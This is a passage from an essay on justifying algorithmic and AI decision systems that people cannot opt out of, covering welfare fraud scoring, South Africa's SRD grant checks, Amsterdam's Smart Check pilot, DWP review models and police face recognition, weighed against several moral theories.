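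Both companies therefore let the buyer direct the model, and they protect third parties mainly by limiting what the buyer may ask for. Those limits work best against obvious abuses. An instruction to recommend suspension whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 5 per cent looks like ordinary policy, and neither company's rules clearly forbid it.

Models may also have priorities that the buyer didn't choose. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after the training that instils a developer's values. This training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change, and the commercial models were at least comparably rigid. When the models had to rank stakeholders, the training changed whom they favoured rather than making them neutral. Park tested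 business decisions, not benefit claims, so his results don't show which way a model would lean in Ines's case. Its rigidity might protect her from an office that wants to ignore her losses, but it might also hinder one that wants to count them.

A buyer can test this before signing a contract. It could run the model twice on the same files, which have a known fraud rate of 13 per cent, and tell it that a wrong suspension costs €50 in the first run and €2,050 in the second. The model should recommend suspension in the first run and continued payment in the second. If it recommends suspension in both, the claimants' losses have no influence on its advice, even when the buyer asks it to count them.

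## What can justify a system that people cannot leave

A claimant who keeps claiming because she needs the rent has not consented to the software that scores her, even if Locke might have inferred consent from her staying. If the software is acceptable, something other than her choice must justify it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that the standards an AI system follows should be justifiable to each stakeholder on grounds that none can reasonably reject. Where people can't agree on such standards, the paper suggests, little may be lost if each party uses an AI system aligned with its own goals. Ines doesn't have that fallback. A fraud score of her own would be useless because the office decides whether to pay her, so the office's system has to be justified.

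Philosophers have developed several standards by which a system that people cannot leave could be justified. It might be acceptable because it produces the best total outcome, because its operators can justify it to each person it affects, because those people can contest what it does to them, or because a fair public procedure authorised it. Most good systems would meet all four standards and most terrible ones would meet none, so it helps to compare the standards using a case that meets some but not others.

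### Fewer mistakes, but about the same people

Suppose a hypothetical welfare office reviews every claim once a year, and its officials wrongly stop payments to a random 10 per cent of claimants each time. A vendor offers a system that would wrongly stop payments to only 5 per cent, but to the same people every year. The system might spread a seasonal worker's summer wages over the whole year and wrongly flag her for hiding income in the winter. It would repeat the error the next year because her work would still be seasonal.

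| Wrongful suspensions in three years | Claimants per 100, officials | Claimants per 100, system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 95 |
| One | 24.3 | 0 |
| Two | 2.7 | 0 |
| Three | 0.1 | 5 |
| Total suspensions | 30 | 15 |

The system halves the number of mistakes and, over three years, cuts the number of people who suffer at least one from 27 in a hundred to five. But the officials get only one claimant in a thousand wrong three years running (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), while the system does so for one in twenty.

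### Adding up the harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that utilitarians treat well-being as the only basic moral value and think we should promote it. They therefore add up gains and losses across people. If each wrongful suspension costs a claimant €2,000, as in the earlier calculation for Ines's office, the officials' mistakes cost €60,000 per 100 claimants over three years, and the system's mistakes cost €30,000. On these figures, a utilitarian would install the system.

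The result changes if each further suspension does more harm than the last. A tenant who can cover the first suspension by borrowing may lose her flat after the third. Suppose three in a row cost €15,000 instead of €6,000. The officials' mistakes then cost about €61,000 and the system's €75,000, so the utilitarian would keep the officials. The totals are equal when three in a row cost about €12,000, or six times as much as one.

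An assessor who uses this standard therefore needs more than the error rate. She also has to find out what repeated mistakes do to people, which few vendors will be able to tell her. But repetition matters to a utilitarian only if it changes total welfare. If the seasonal worker's losses didn't build up, the assessor could tell her only that other people had gained more than she had lost.

### The person with the strongest complaint

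T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), starts from what people can justify to one another. On his account, an act is wrong if any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" would forbid it. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so a hundred small complaints can't combine to outweigh one large one. Her objection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden somebody else more heavily.

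The seasonal worker's complaint is about three wrongful suspensions. Someone whom the officials would have wrongly suspended once can complain about going back to them, but that complaint is smaller, and it makes no difference that 24 in every hundred people have it. This seems to favour the officials, although they would also wrongly suspend a few people three times. In a city with 10,000 claimants, this would happen to about ten people, compared with 500 under the system, and each of the ten would have the same complaint as the seasonal worker.

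Some contractualists break such ties with an argument about a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five. The lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, which leaves four claims unbalanced. A lifeguard who ignored those four would be acting as if the swimmers weren't there. By the same reasoning, the claims of ten of the system's 500 victims balance those of the ten officials, and 490 claims remain. Critics suspect that this brings back the adding up of claims that contractualists meant to avoid.

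The result also depends on whether people judge the system before or after they know whom it fails. Afterwards, the seasonal worker knows that she lost. If nobody yet knew whom the system would fail, each claimant would be trading a 27 per cent chance of at least one wrongful suspension for a 5 per cent chance of three, which many could reasonably accept. In 1998 Scanlon favoured judging afterwards, but he and most other contractualists now give at least some weight to how people would judge beforehand. Otherwise they would struggle to justify letting anyone drive, since in a large city some blameless driver will eventually kill a pedestrian.

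But after the first year, the office can find out whom the system gets wrong. Two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm show why this matters. Many people think a city may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. Many also think the city may not forbid a driver to brake for the pedestrian in front of him, even if the delay would kill five patients. Installing the system resembles the speeding policy, but leaving it unchanged after the seasonal worker has proved her case resembles refusing to brake, and everyone else has far less at stake than the five patients do.

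She can also point to a better alternative than the officials. If the office permanently corrected the error about each person after the first mistake, the system would make five mistakes per 100 claimants in three years instead of 15, and nobody would suffer more than one. Even if only four in five attempts at correction worked, there would be about six mistakes, and 0.2 per cent of claimants would suffer three. The burden on other people is some staff time, so it is hard to see who could reasonably insist on keeping the system uncorrected.

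Spreading the mistakes around at random would be a worse remedy. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that argues for randomness in algorithmic decisions, relies on Broome's theory of claims, as Jain and colleagues do. If the office tossed a coin for each of the system's flags and ignored half of them, the seasonal worker's chance of three suspensions would fall from certainty to one in eight. But half of the fraudsters the system catches would also escape. And because the worker is owed her payments in full, even a one-in-eight chance is too high.

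How a burden is distributed can make a complaint about it stronger. The encyclopedia compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. The racist principle is worse for the people it burdens, even if they lose no more money, because it also fails to respect them. If most of the 5 per cent were migrants or disabled people, they could raise an objection that the officials' random victims couldn't.

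In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling apply a related idea to AI. They criticise two common goals for AI systems: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. These goals, they argue, give too little guidance when several parties are involved and do too little to address the need to justify a system to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling would instead align AI with principles produced by a fair process. A system that does what the caseworker asks may well help him, but the office would still owe the seasonal worker a justification.

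### Power without a come-back

While contractualists ask whether an arrangement is justifiable to a person, civic republicans ask whether she lives at someone else's mercy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their idea of political liberty as independence from arbitrary power and associates the modern view especially with Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner. The encyclopedia's archived entry *Republicanism* (2003) describes an imagined case in which a person's welfare depends on other people's decisions and she has "no physical or legal recourse". In the classic example, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never mistreats him, because the master could.

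A republican therefore can't choose between the officials and the system by their error rates alone. Officials who stop payments without hearing objections dominate claimants, and so does an office with flawless software if it can tighten the threshold whenever it likes. A republican would want to know whether the seasonal worker can make someone reopen her case, whether that person must restore her payments if she is right, and whether this can happen before she loses her flat. Her third suspension strongly suggests that she had no real chance to contest the first, because otherwise the office would have learned how seasonal work differs from hidden income.

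Republicans also have a reason to object before anything goes wrong. Someone who depends on an official's goodwill may flatter him or keep quiet about his mistakes. Software has the small advantage that a claimant can't flatter a score, but she may still turn down legitimate work if she thinks irregular wages will count against her.

In *Lecture I*, the philosopher Seth Lazar prefers to think of liberty as protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it. He argues that we can't remove the possibility of domination and shouldn't try to, and that the republican ideal combines several concerns that we understand better separately. His version gives a clearer result in the example, where the system removes the 10 per cent yearly risk for 95 claimants in a hundred and raises it to certainty for the other five. But the republicans' practical demand for a right to contest decisions still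 stands despite his criticism, because that right stops the office from having the final say, even though it doesn't make wrongful interference impossible.

### Authorisation by the people affected

Lazar thinks people may exercise power through algorithms only for justified ends, by legitimate procedures and with the authority to do so. His main examples are platforms and search engines, though he includes surveillance and the software that monitors warehouse workers. He sets these conditions because power threatens three democratic values: liberty, equal standing, and people's joint control over the terms of their shared life. A more accurate fraud score can help protect liberty, but it doesn't give people joint control if one manager decides for 10,000 claimants how many wrongful suspensions the city should accept to catch a fraudster.

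According to a familiar democratic principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) contrasts letting affected stakeholders determine what an AI system should aim for with leaving this to experts on values. Claimants may know less about ethics than experts do, but they know what a missed payment leads to and have to live with the result.

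However, having a say may not protect people. If the claimants voted after the first year, when they knew whom the system fails, they could choose to keep it by 95 votes to five. The vote would be free, equal and well informed, but it would let the office keep withholding money from the same people indefinitely. Fair procedure therefore can't be the only standard. This result violates Lazar's requirement of justified ends. It also conflicts with his value of equal standing, because an office that keeps wronging the same minority is hardly treating them as equals.

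Authorisation also has to cover what the system does. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, imagine a public that deliberates and votes on the principles and training examples for a sentencing tool. After training, the tool recommends long prison terms for minor drug offences. The voters could not have predicted this from the principles and can't fully trace it afterwards, so Schuster and Kilov conclude that the vote doesn't make the recommendations legitimate. Similarly, a council that approves "a more accurate fraud system" hasn't approved three suspensions in a row for seasonal workers, unless someone told it about them.

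The authorisation can go out of date too. Lazar points out that governments usually have to introduce big legal changes gradually and publicly, because laws work best when people follow them voluntarily. But one person can change an algorithm that affects billions, and Lazar's example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed. A welfare office could lower its threshold from 85 to 70 on a Friday and flag 350 more people by Monday. If the council had approved the system at 85, the office would need new authorisation to use 70.

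### Nobody chose their caseworker either

Defenders of these systems have a good reply. Ines never chose her caseworker, and defendants don't choose their judges. If we accept the power these officials have over people who can't leave, it seems inconsistent to demand more of software, particularly if it makes fewer mistakes.

Human decisions leave room for improvement. Schuster and Kilov observe that whether someone gets a traffic fine or a warning, a pass or a fail, or a new kidney can depend largely on who decides and under what conditions. Software can apply one detailed procedure to everyone. Hedden and Raghavan think algorithms can make decisions more consistent, though they note that many people doubt algorithms will reduce bias. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm determines every outcome than when many interact.

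Some of the best-known evidence that algorithms can outperform officials comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York City judges' decisions with a statistical model's predictions. They estimated that following the model could have reduced the failures that bail is meant to prevent, such as missed court dates, by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people. Alternatively, following it could have reduced the number of people jailed by up to about 42 per cent without more failures.

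These were simulations, but later research studied judges who were given an algorithm's recommendations. In 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported that about 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better. In benefits, however, Michigan's fraud findings held up far less often when the computer had worked alone than when staff had taken part, although the two groups of cases may have differed. A general claim that algorithms beat officials therefore can't justify any particular system. The office would have to compare its own system with its own officials on the same claims.

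Even a fair comparison of average accuracy would miss the problem in the example, which is how the mistakes are distributed. Schuster and Kilov illustrate this with self-driving cars that protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Some human drivers do the same, but a pedestrian's risk then depends largely on which driver she meets. If most cars shared the policy, the transport system itself would disadvantage pedestrians.

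It is less clear how often real systems fail the same people repeatedly. Hedden and Raghavan consider the worry that a single hiring algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year and find it unproven. They argue that a decent algorithm responds to things that change, such as recent performance and new credentials. They also point out that varied decision-makers may be just as rigid, since combining many judgements makes results more accurate and therefore usually steadier. Steady results are good when they are right, since someone who qualifies for a benefit every year should receive it every year.

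The example's extreme assumption can therefore be challenged, but the system still does worse on repeated mistakes under a much weaker one. Suppose a person whom the system gets wrong has only a 50 per cent chance of another mistake in each following year. The chance of three in a row is then 1.25 per cent, still more than twelve times the officials' 0.1 per cent. The two figures are equal when the chance of a repeat is about 14 per cent. Officials' mistakes may repeat as well. Ines may be suspended a second time because the same caseworker reviews her every year and distrusts her, or because a colleague's suspicious note stays in her file. An assessor should therefore ask for the repeat rates of both the system and the officials.

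Software also differs from human caseworkers in scale. A prejudiced caseworker with 200 files can do a lot of damage, but only to the people in those files, while a faulty rule in the software affects all 10,000 claimants at once. Software is also easier to repair, because one good correction reaches everyone, whereas retraining 50 caseworkers takes months and may not work on all of them. Whether the wider harm or the easier repair matters more depends on whether anyone is looking for faults.

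Ines may also be able to persuade a caseworker. She can explain that her employer paid two months' wages at once, and he can see that this makes sense even if no form has a box for it. A scoring system can't take account of a reason that its designers didn't provide for. This is a loss for people with unusual circumstances, though a smaller one if the caseworker is too busy to listen. Persuasion also favours claimants who are articulate, fluent in his language or likeable. A language model could take her explanation into account, but a fraudster could give it the same explanation.

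However, she has no more choice about a caseworker than about a program, and either may be biased. Neither can give a completely reliable account of how it reached a decision. Schuster and Kilov think people have good reason to accept unelected decision-makers when democratic institutions oversee them, at least indirectly, and the decision-makers also give reasonable justifications that people can contest. Public health officials who restrict smoking, for instance, work in institutions that voters ultimately control, and can cite the dangers of second-hand smoke.

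This test is less demanding than Scanlon's because Schuster and Kilov require only some good reason to accept a decision, not reasons that nobody could reject. Defenders of software are right that a lack of choice doesn't by itself make a system unjustifiable, since people don't choose their caseworkers either. But a caseworker's power is acceptable because it comes with supervision and reasons. An office that replaces caseworkers with software and drops both can't justify the software by comparing it to them.

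### Wants and entitlements

Systems that people cannot leave will always suit some of them badly, and much of that is tolerable. Ines may dislike the tone of the automated letters, prefer to deal with a person, or think that the office worries too much about fraud. The office can't satisfy every claimant, and if it decided these matters openly and for decent reasons, it doesn't wrong those who dislike the result, though it should still fix whatever it easily can.

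The same goes for some serious moral disagreements. Schuster and Kilov imagine a public divided over whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on the organ waiting list. Reasonable people hold both views, and any policy will go against one side. If the public deliberates and then holds a referendum, the losing side has a political reason to accept the result, even though it still thinks the policy is wrong.

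An unmet entitlement is different, because the office may not weigh the rent it owes Ines, or her right to a decision based on true facts, against convenience as if it were a preference. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that where egalitarian norms of justice apply, AI must be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. It can be hard to tell the two apart, since what looks like a preference may turn out to be an entitlement. A sighted claimant who wants her letters in large print has a preference, but large print may be the only way for a nearly blind claimant to learn what the office has decided.

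No benefits office can avoid every mistake, so an entitlement can't be a guarantee against error. The office may be justified in taking a small, evenly spread risk of wrongly suspending people's payments, just as a city may allow driving despite the risk of accidents. But the office still owes a claimant her money if it wrongly suspends her payments, and once it knows it has made a mistake, it can no longer use uncertainty as an excuse.

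Offices sometimes answer that the claimant should have spoken up. On Scanlon's view of responsibility, a person has to bear a burden herself if others did enough to give her the chance to avoid it, even if she never consciously chose to let the chance go. Someone who forgets to collect her theatre tickets by the deadline has nobody else to blame for missing the play. The same could be true of a claimant who ignores three clear letters about a discrepancy in her file, but not of Ines, who didn't know that the score existed.

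Secrecy would remain a problem even if it reduced mistakes. In a case that contractualists discuss, city officials have to remove hazardous waste. If they warn everyone, some people will come to look and damage their lungs. If they work in secret, fewer people will fall ill, but those who do will have had no chance to protect themselves. Contractualists defend the warning, partly because officials who hide the danger aren't treating the public as responsible adults. An office could defend a secret score in a similar way, perhaps because fraudsters would otherwise learn to beat it. That might justify keeping the formula confidential, but not hiding from an honest claimant that the office has her income wrong.

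The office has to change how the system treats the seasonal worker's wages as well as repay the money she missed. If it only paid her back, it would suspend her again the following winter.

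## Deciding whether the system may be used at all

A person who can leave an AI system can try it and reject it if it serves her badly. But Ines would find out that the fraud score mishandles irregular wages only when her rent money stopped, so the office has to be willing to reject the system on her behalf before it affects any real claims.

Before buying the software, the office should ask whether it may legally use it and whether the software measures the criteria set by law. It should then find out whether the software does better than its present caseworkers on claims that weren't used to develop it, and who would bear the consequences of its mistakes. Finally, the office should write down what result would make it stop using the software.

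The office should settle whether it has the legal power to score claimants, and whether the software measures the right thing, before it considers accuracy. If either answer is no, better accuracy won't help. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes the second concern from social science, where a measurement is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture, and turns it into questions for developers to discuss and document when deciding whether to build a tool. The office has to set its stopping rule before it sees the results, because once it has spent the money it will be tempted to call any result a success.

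### Seven ways that predictions about people fail

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about her on the prediction. They list seven recurring shortcomings and look for them in eight real systems, including ones that predict reoffending and child neglect. The examples in the table apply their list to an invented fraud score.

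| Shortcoming | How it might appear in a fraud score |
|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | The score finds a muddled claim, and the office suspends it when a phone call would have fixed it |
| The software predicts a stand-in for what matters | It learns whom investigators pursued, not who committed fraud |
| The training data don't match the people it is used on | It learned from suspicious claims and now scores everybody |
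| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Two claimants have identical files and only one is honest |
| Technical fixes don't cure unequal treatment of groups | Equalising one kind of error makes another less equal |
| People can't effectively contest the decision | Ines can correct a wage figure but can't argue with a statistical pattern |
| People change their behaviour | Fraudsters learn what to hide, and honest claimants avoid casual work |

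Wang and her colleagues conclude that these shortcomings undermine the usual claims that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient. They also conclude that developers should have to overcome the shortcomings before anyone accepts such a system as legitimate.

One reply is that caseworkers also make predictions, and theirs may be worse. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 56 years of research and found that statistical predictions were about 13 per cent more accurate than clinicians'. Several of the seven shortcomings also apply to a caseworker, who may have learned from the same old files and whose hunches are hard to contest. This is a good answer to anyone who compares software with a perfect official but, like the bail research, it doesn't show that a particular product predicts better than a particular office's staff.

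Many of the shortcomings are also more severe in some systems than in others. An office can measure, for example, how far a system's accuracy drops on new claims. The list is therefore more convincing as a set of things to check than as a reason to reject every predictive system.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) objects that theorists often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with values such as accuracy and fairness. An office could still lack the right to use a system that had none of the seven faults.

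Much also depends on what officials do with a prediction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues for judging these systems as interventions, by what happens to people after officials act. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares improving predictions with expanding an office's capacity when the aim is to help those at greatest risk, such as Germans likely to face long-term unemployment. Someone wrongly flagged by such a programme is offered help she doesn't need, which is a much smaller problem than losing her rent money.

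### South Africa's bank checks

A system can measure something accurately and still fail because the legal test depends on something else. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults aged 18 to 59 who have too little to live on. The income limit is R624 a month. To apply it, the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) had banks check how much money each applicant's account had received that month, and rejected applicants whose total was above the limit. The check used a fixed rule, not machine learning.

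Suppose a woman earns R300 by washing clothes, and her brother deposits R400 for their mother's medicine. The bank correctly reports R700 in deposits, and she loses the grant although she earned less than half the limit.

The High Court in Pretoria held the bank checks unconstitutional in January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The court interpreted "income" as money that someone regularly receives from work, business or investments. "Financial support" counted only if it was regular and the person had a legal right to it. Under these definitions, the brother's deposit is neither income nor financial support. The court also struck down SASSA's checks against government databases, which both sides accepted were unreliable because the government didn't keep them up to date.

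Twala also found that the state kept using the bank checks to reduce the number of beneficiaries. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had insufficient means but budgeted for 10.5 million. As with Ines's office, a wrongful rejection seriously harmed the applicant and saved the buyer money.

Nobody has established how many people the checks wrongly excluded. The applicants cited a 2021 research report which suggested that old unemployment data could be causing the false rejection of 35 per cent of eligible people, or about 4.5 million of 13 million. The judgment records this as part of their argument, not as a finding. The estimate also predates the 2022 regulations, so it shouldn't serve as an error rate for the bank checks.

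The state appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the state's lawyers argued that about 15 million people were on the system and that reviewing them by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". People the databases wrongly excluded could appeal. The opposing lawyer replied that if the government wants fewer beneficiaries, it should change the eligibility criteria openly.

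The state is right that it can't interview 15 million people every month, but its check already singles out the accounts with deposits above the limit, so SASSA could ask those applicants what the money was for before rejecting them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has begun asking banks to flag benefit claimants who may have undeclared savings or have stayed abroad too long. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* describes a flag as a reason for further enquiries and not a sign of wrongdoing. Whether staff treat it that way will depend on how many flags they have to get through.

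When the appeal court heard the case, SASSA was still checking bank accounts every month. The court reserved judgment. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the social development department was still waiting for the ruling when it later briefed Parliament, and could not finalise its plans for a permanent benefit without it.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

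Amsterdam took much more care. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to replace caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications, which determines whom investigators look into. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of their investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

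The city chose an explainable boosting machine, whose predictions are easier to trace than those of most models. The model scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets and how many addresses the city had on file for her, but not gender, nationality or age. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which created two problems. It was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases also had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7 per cent of people in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

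The city first tried the model on recent applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. This was a good way to get fresh data without experimenting on people's income. The model was biased against migrants, though how biased depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
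|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. Flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it considered needless investigations a burden that the groups should share equally.

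To correct the bias, the data scientists reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases that warranted investigation, they gave less weight to those of applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those of applicants with a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that needed no investigation. This almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, grew.

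The city also tested its caseworkers, which few buyers do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny.

Most of these gains disappeared in the 2023 live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold for flagging applications would have corrected the number of investigations, but not the new bias.

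The pilot may have been too small to measure that bias well. If the model wrongly flagged 50 of 800 men and 61 of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22 per cent higher, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11 people. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said only that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months of testing.

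The accounts also differ on whether the pilot included a proper comparison. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications at the same time. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city gave up its best evidence on whether the model performed better than its caseworkers just when the results began to affect people.

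The people subject to the system had objected long before. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end, but the city went ahead. The council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that checking everyone by algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. That figure excludes honest mistakes, which Smart Check was also meant to catch. But the council's main objection was to scoring applicants at all, which no bias test could address.

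In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. By the city's estimate, it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that stopping the pilot was also a choice to rely on caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected.

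He is right about the caseworkers, but that doesn't make the decision wrong. The case for Smart Check was that it would bother fewer people and find more errors, and it did neither. Another year of tests could have been reasonable if, as in the first trial, they had no consequences for applicants. The city could then have used the same method to work on the caseworkers' bias, which remains a problem with or without the software.

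### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

The DWP is testing a machine-learning model that selects which claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, get a Targeted Case Review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff decide what happens to each claim and that some of the model's criteria are secret. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error.

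That figure describes the review programme, not the new model, but it is roughly what the model has to beat. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives a similar figure, 20 per cent of reviewed claims in 2024–25, and says this was below what the department expected. CPAG, a charity that campaigns against child poverty, reports in *DWP's Targeted Case Review* that the department had assumed about 30 per cent.

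At 21 per cent, 1,000 reviews find 210 incorrect claims and nothing wrong with the other 790. If the model reached 30 per cent, the department could find the same 210 errors with 700 reviews, and only 490 people would be reviewed needlessly. That would be a real benefit to claimants, but only if the department did fewer reviews. If it kept doing 1,000, it would find 300 errors, and the number of needless reviews would fall only to 700.

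Savings are a poor substitute for this comparison. The National Audit Office estimates that the programme saved £581 million by March 2025, 11 per cent more than the department expected, even though reviews in the final year found errors less often than expected. The department can therefore meet its financial target while putting more people than planned through needless reviews. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. Such interviews can reveal burdens that the savings figures leave out, though a group of 22 can't show how common those burdens are.

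A fair trial would divide reviews at random between claims the model picks and claims the present method picks, without telling reviewers which is which. Reviewers should also check some claims chosen at random. Otherwise the department would learn nothing about errors that both methods miss, or about whether either method singles out a group whose claims contain no more errors than anyone else's. The Administrative Fairness Lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

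The department's most senior official, Sarah Healey, has said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. A stopping rule would need numerical thresholds, such as at least 27 errors per 100 reviews and a maximum gap between groups. For an earlier model that checks requests for advance payments, the department published a fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which weighs the statistical results against the scale of fraud and the safeguards in place. All of these are reasonable to consider, but if the department sets no limits beforehand, it could use a large enough fraud problem to excuse almost any disparity.

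### Police face recognition

With live face recognition, police cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Suppose the cameras scan 50,000 faces, and ten of them belong to people on the list. The software detects 80 per cent of those ten and raises one false alert for every 10,000 other faces. The police get eight true alerts and five false ones, so an officer who responds to an alert has a 62 per cent chance of stopping the right person.

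If only one wanted person walks past, the expected number of true alerts falls to 0.8, but the expected number of false alerts is still five. Only about one alert in seven is then correct, although the software is the same.

Real results have varied widely. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of South Wales Police's 2,470 facial recognition alerts (93 per cent) were false. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested newer software used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. At the recommended threshold, the software detected 89 per cent of the volunteers on the watchlist. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. A longer watchlist produces more false matches because each passer-by's face is compared with more people.

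The Metropolitan Police's own report for the year to September 2025 gives much better figures. The force scanned more than 3 million faces, and only ten of its 2,077 alerts were false. The scans led to 962 arrests. A stricter threshold probably explains part of the improvement, but the force can't count the wanted people the system missed.

Eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged were Black. The force called the imbalance statistically insignificant, but that depends on how many of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If 40 per cent were, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 80 times. If 70 per cent were, that result would be unsurprising. To judge whether the errors fall disproportionately on Black people, the force needs to know the racial make-up of the crowds it scans as well as the total number of mistakes.

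The harm from a false alert also varies. An officer may see at once that the faces don't match, or may detain the wrong person. In February 2024, an alert near London Bridge led officers to stop and question Shaun Thompson, a community worker who was not the man on the watchlist.

The best-known wrongful arrests in the United States came from a different use of the technology, in which detectives search a large database for a face from a crime scene. Such a search can return the closest match even when the culprit isn't in the database, and a witness may then also pick out the innocent person who resembles him. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a watch theft he had nothing to do with, and held him for about 30 hours. In January 2025, the Washington Post counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match.

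Police need legal authority to scan people, whatever the system's error rates. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal for England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully on Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. Its data protection assessment was deficient, and it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not ban the technology, and it found the interference with Bridges's privacy proportionate. The judgment therefore requires police forces to have clear rules and check for bias, but it does not limit how many innocent people they may scan to find one suspect.

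Parliament had not answered that question either when the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025. Police relied on their common-law powers, within limits set by human rights, equality and data protection law, and followed national guidance from the College of Policing.

The United States has no general federal statute on police face recognition, so the rules vary by place. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using it. Since October 2024, Maryland has limited it to listed serious crimes and has not let a match serve as the only basis for probable cause, the evidence police need for an arrest. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a match, or put a suspect in a photo line-up without independent evidence linking him to the crime. Without that evidence, a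 witness who picks the software's lookalike may seem to confirm the match while only repeating its mistake.

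## Giving reasons a person can act on

Even a system that passes every test before use will turn down some people it should have accepted. The buyer usually can't tell which ones, but the people themselves may be able to if they know why they were rejected. Reasons can also show people who were correctly rejected what to change before they apply again. Credit is a good setting for studying both uses because American lenders have had to give reasons for decades and the EU's highest court ruled on automated credit checks in 2025.

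### A true reason that doesn't help

In an invented example, a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

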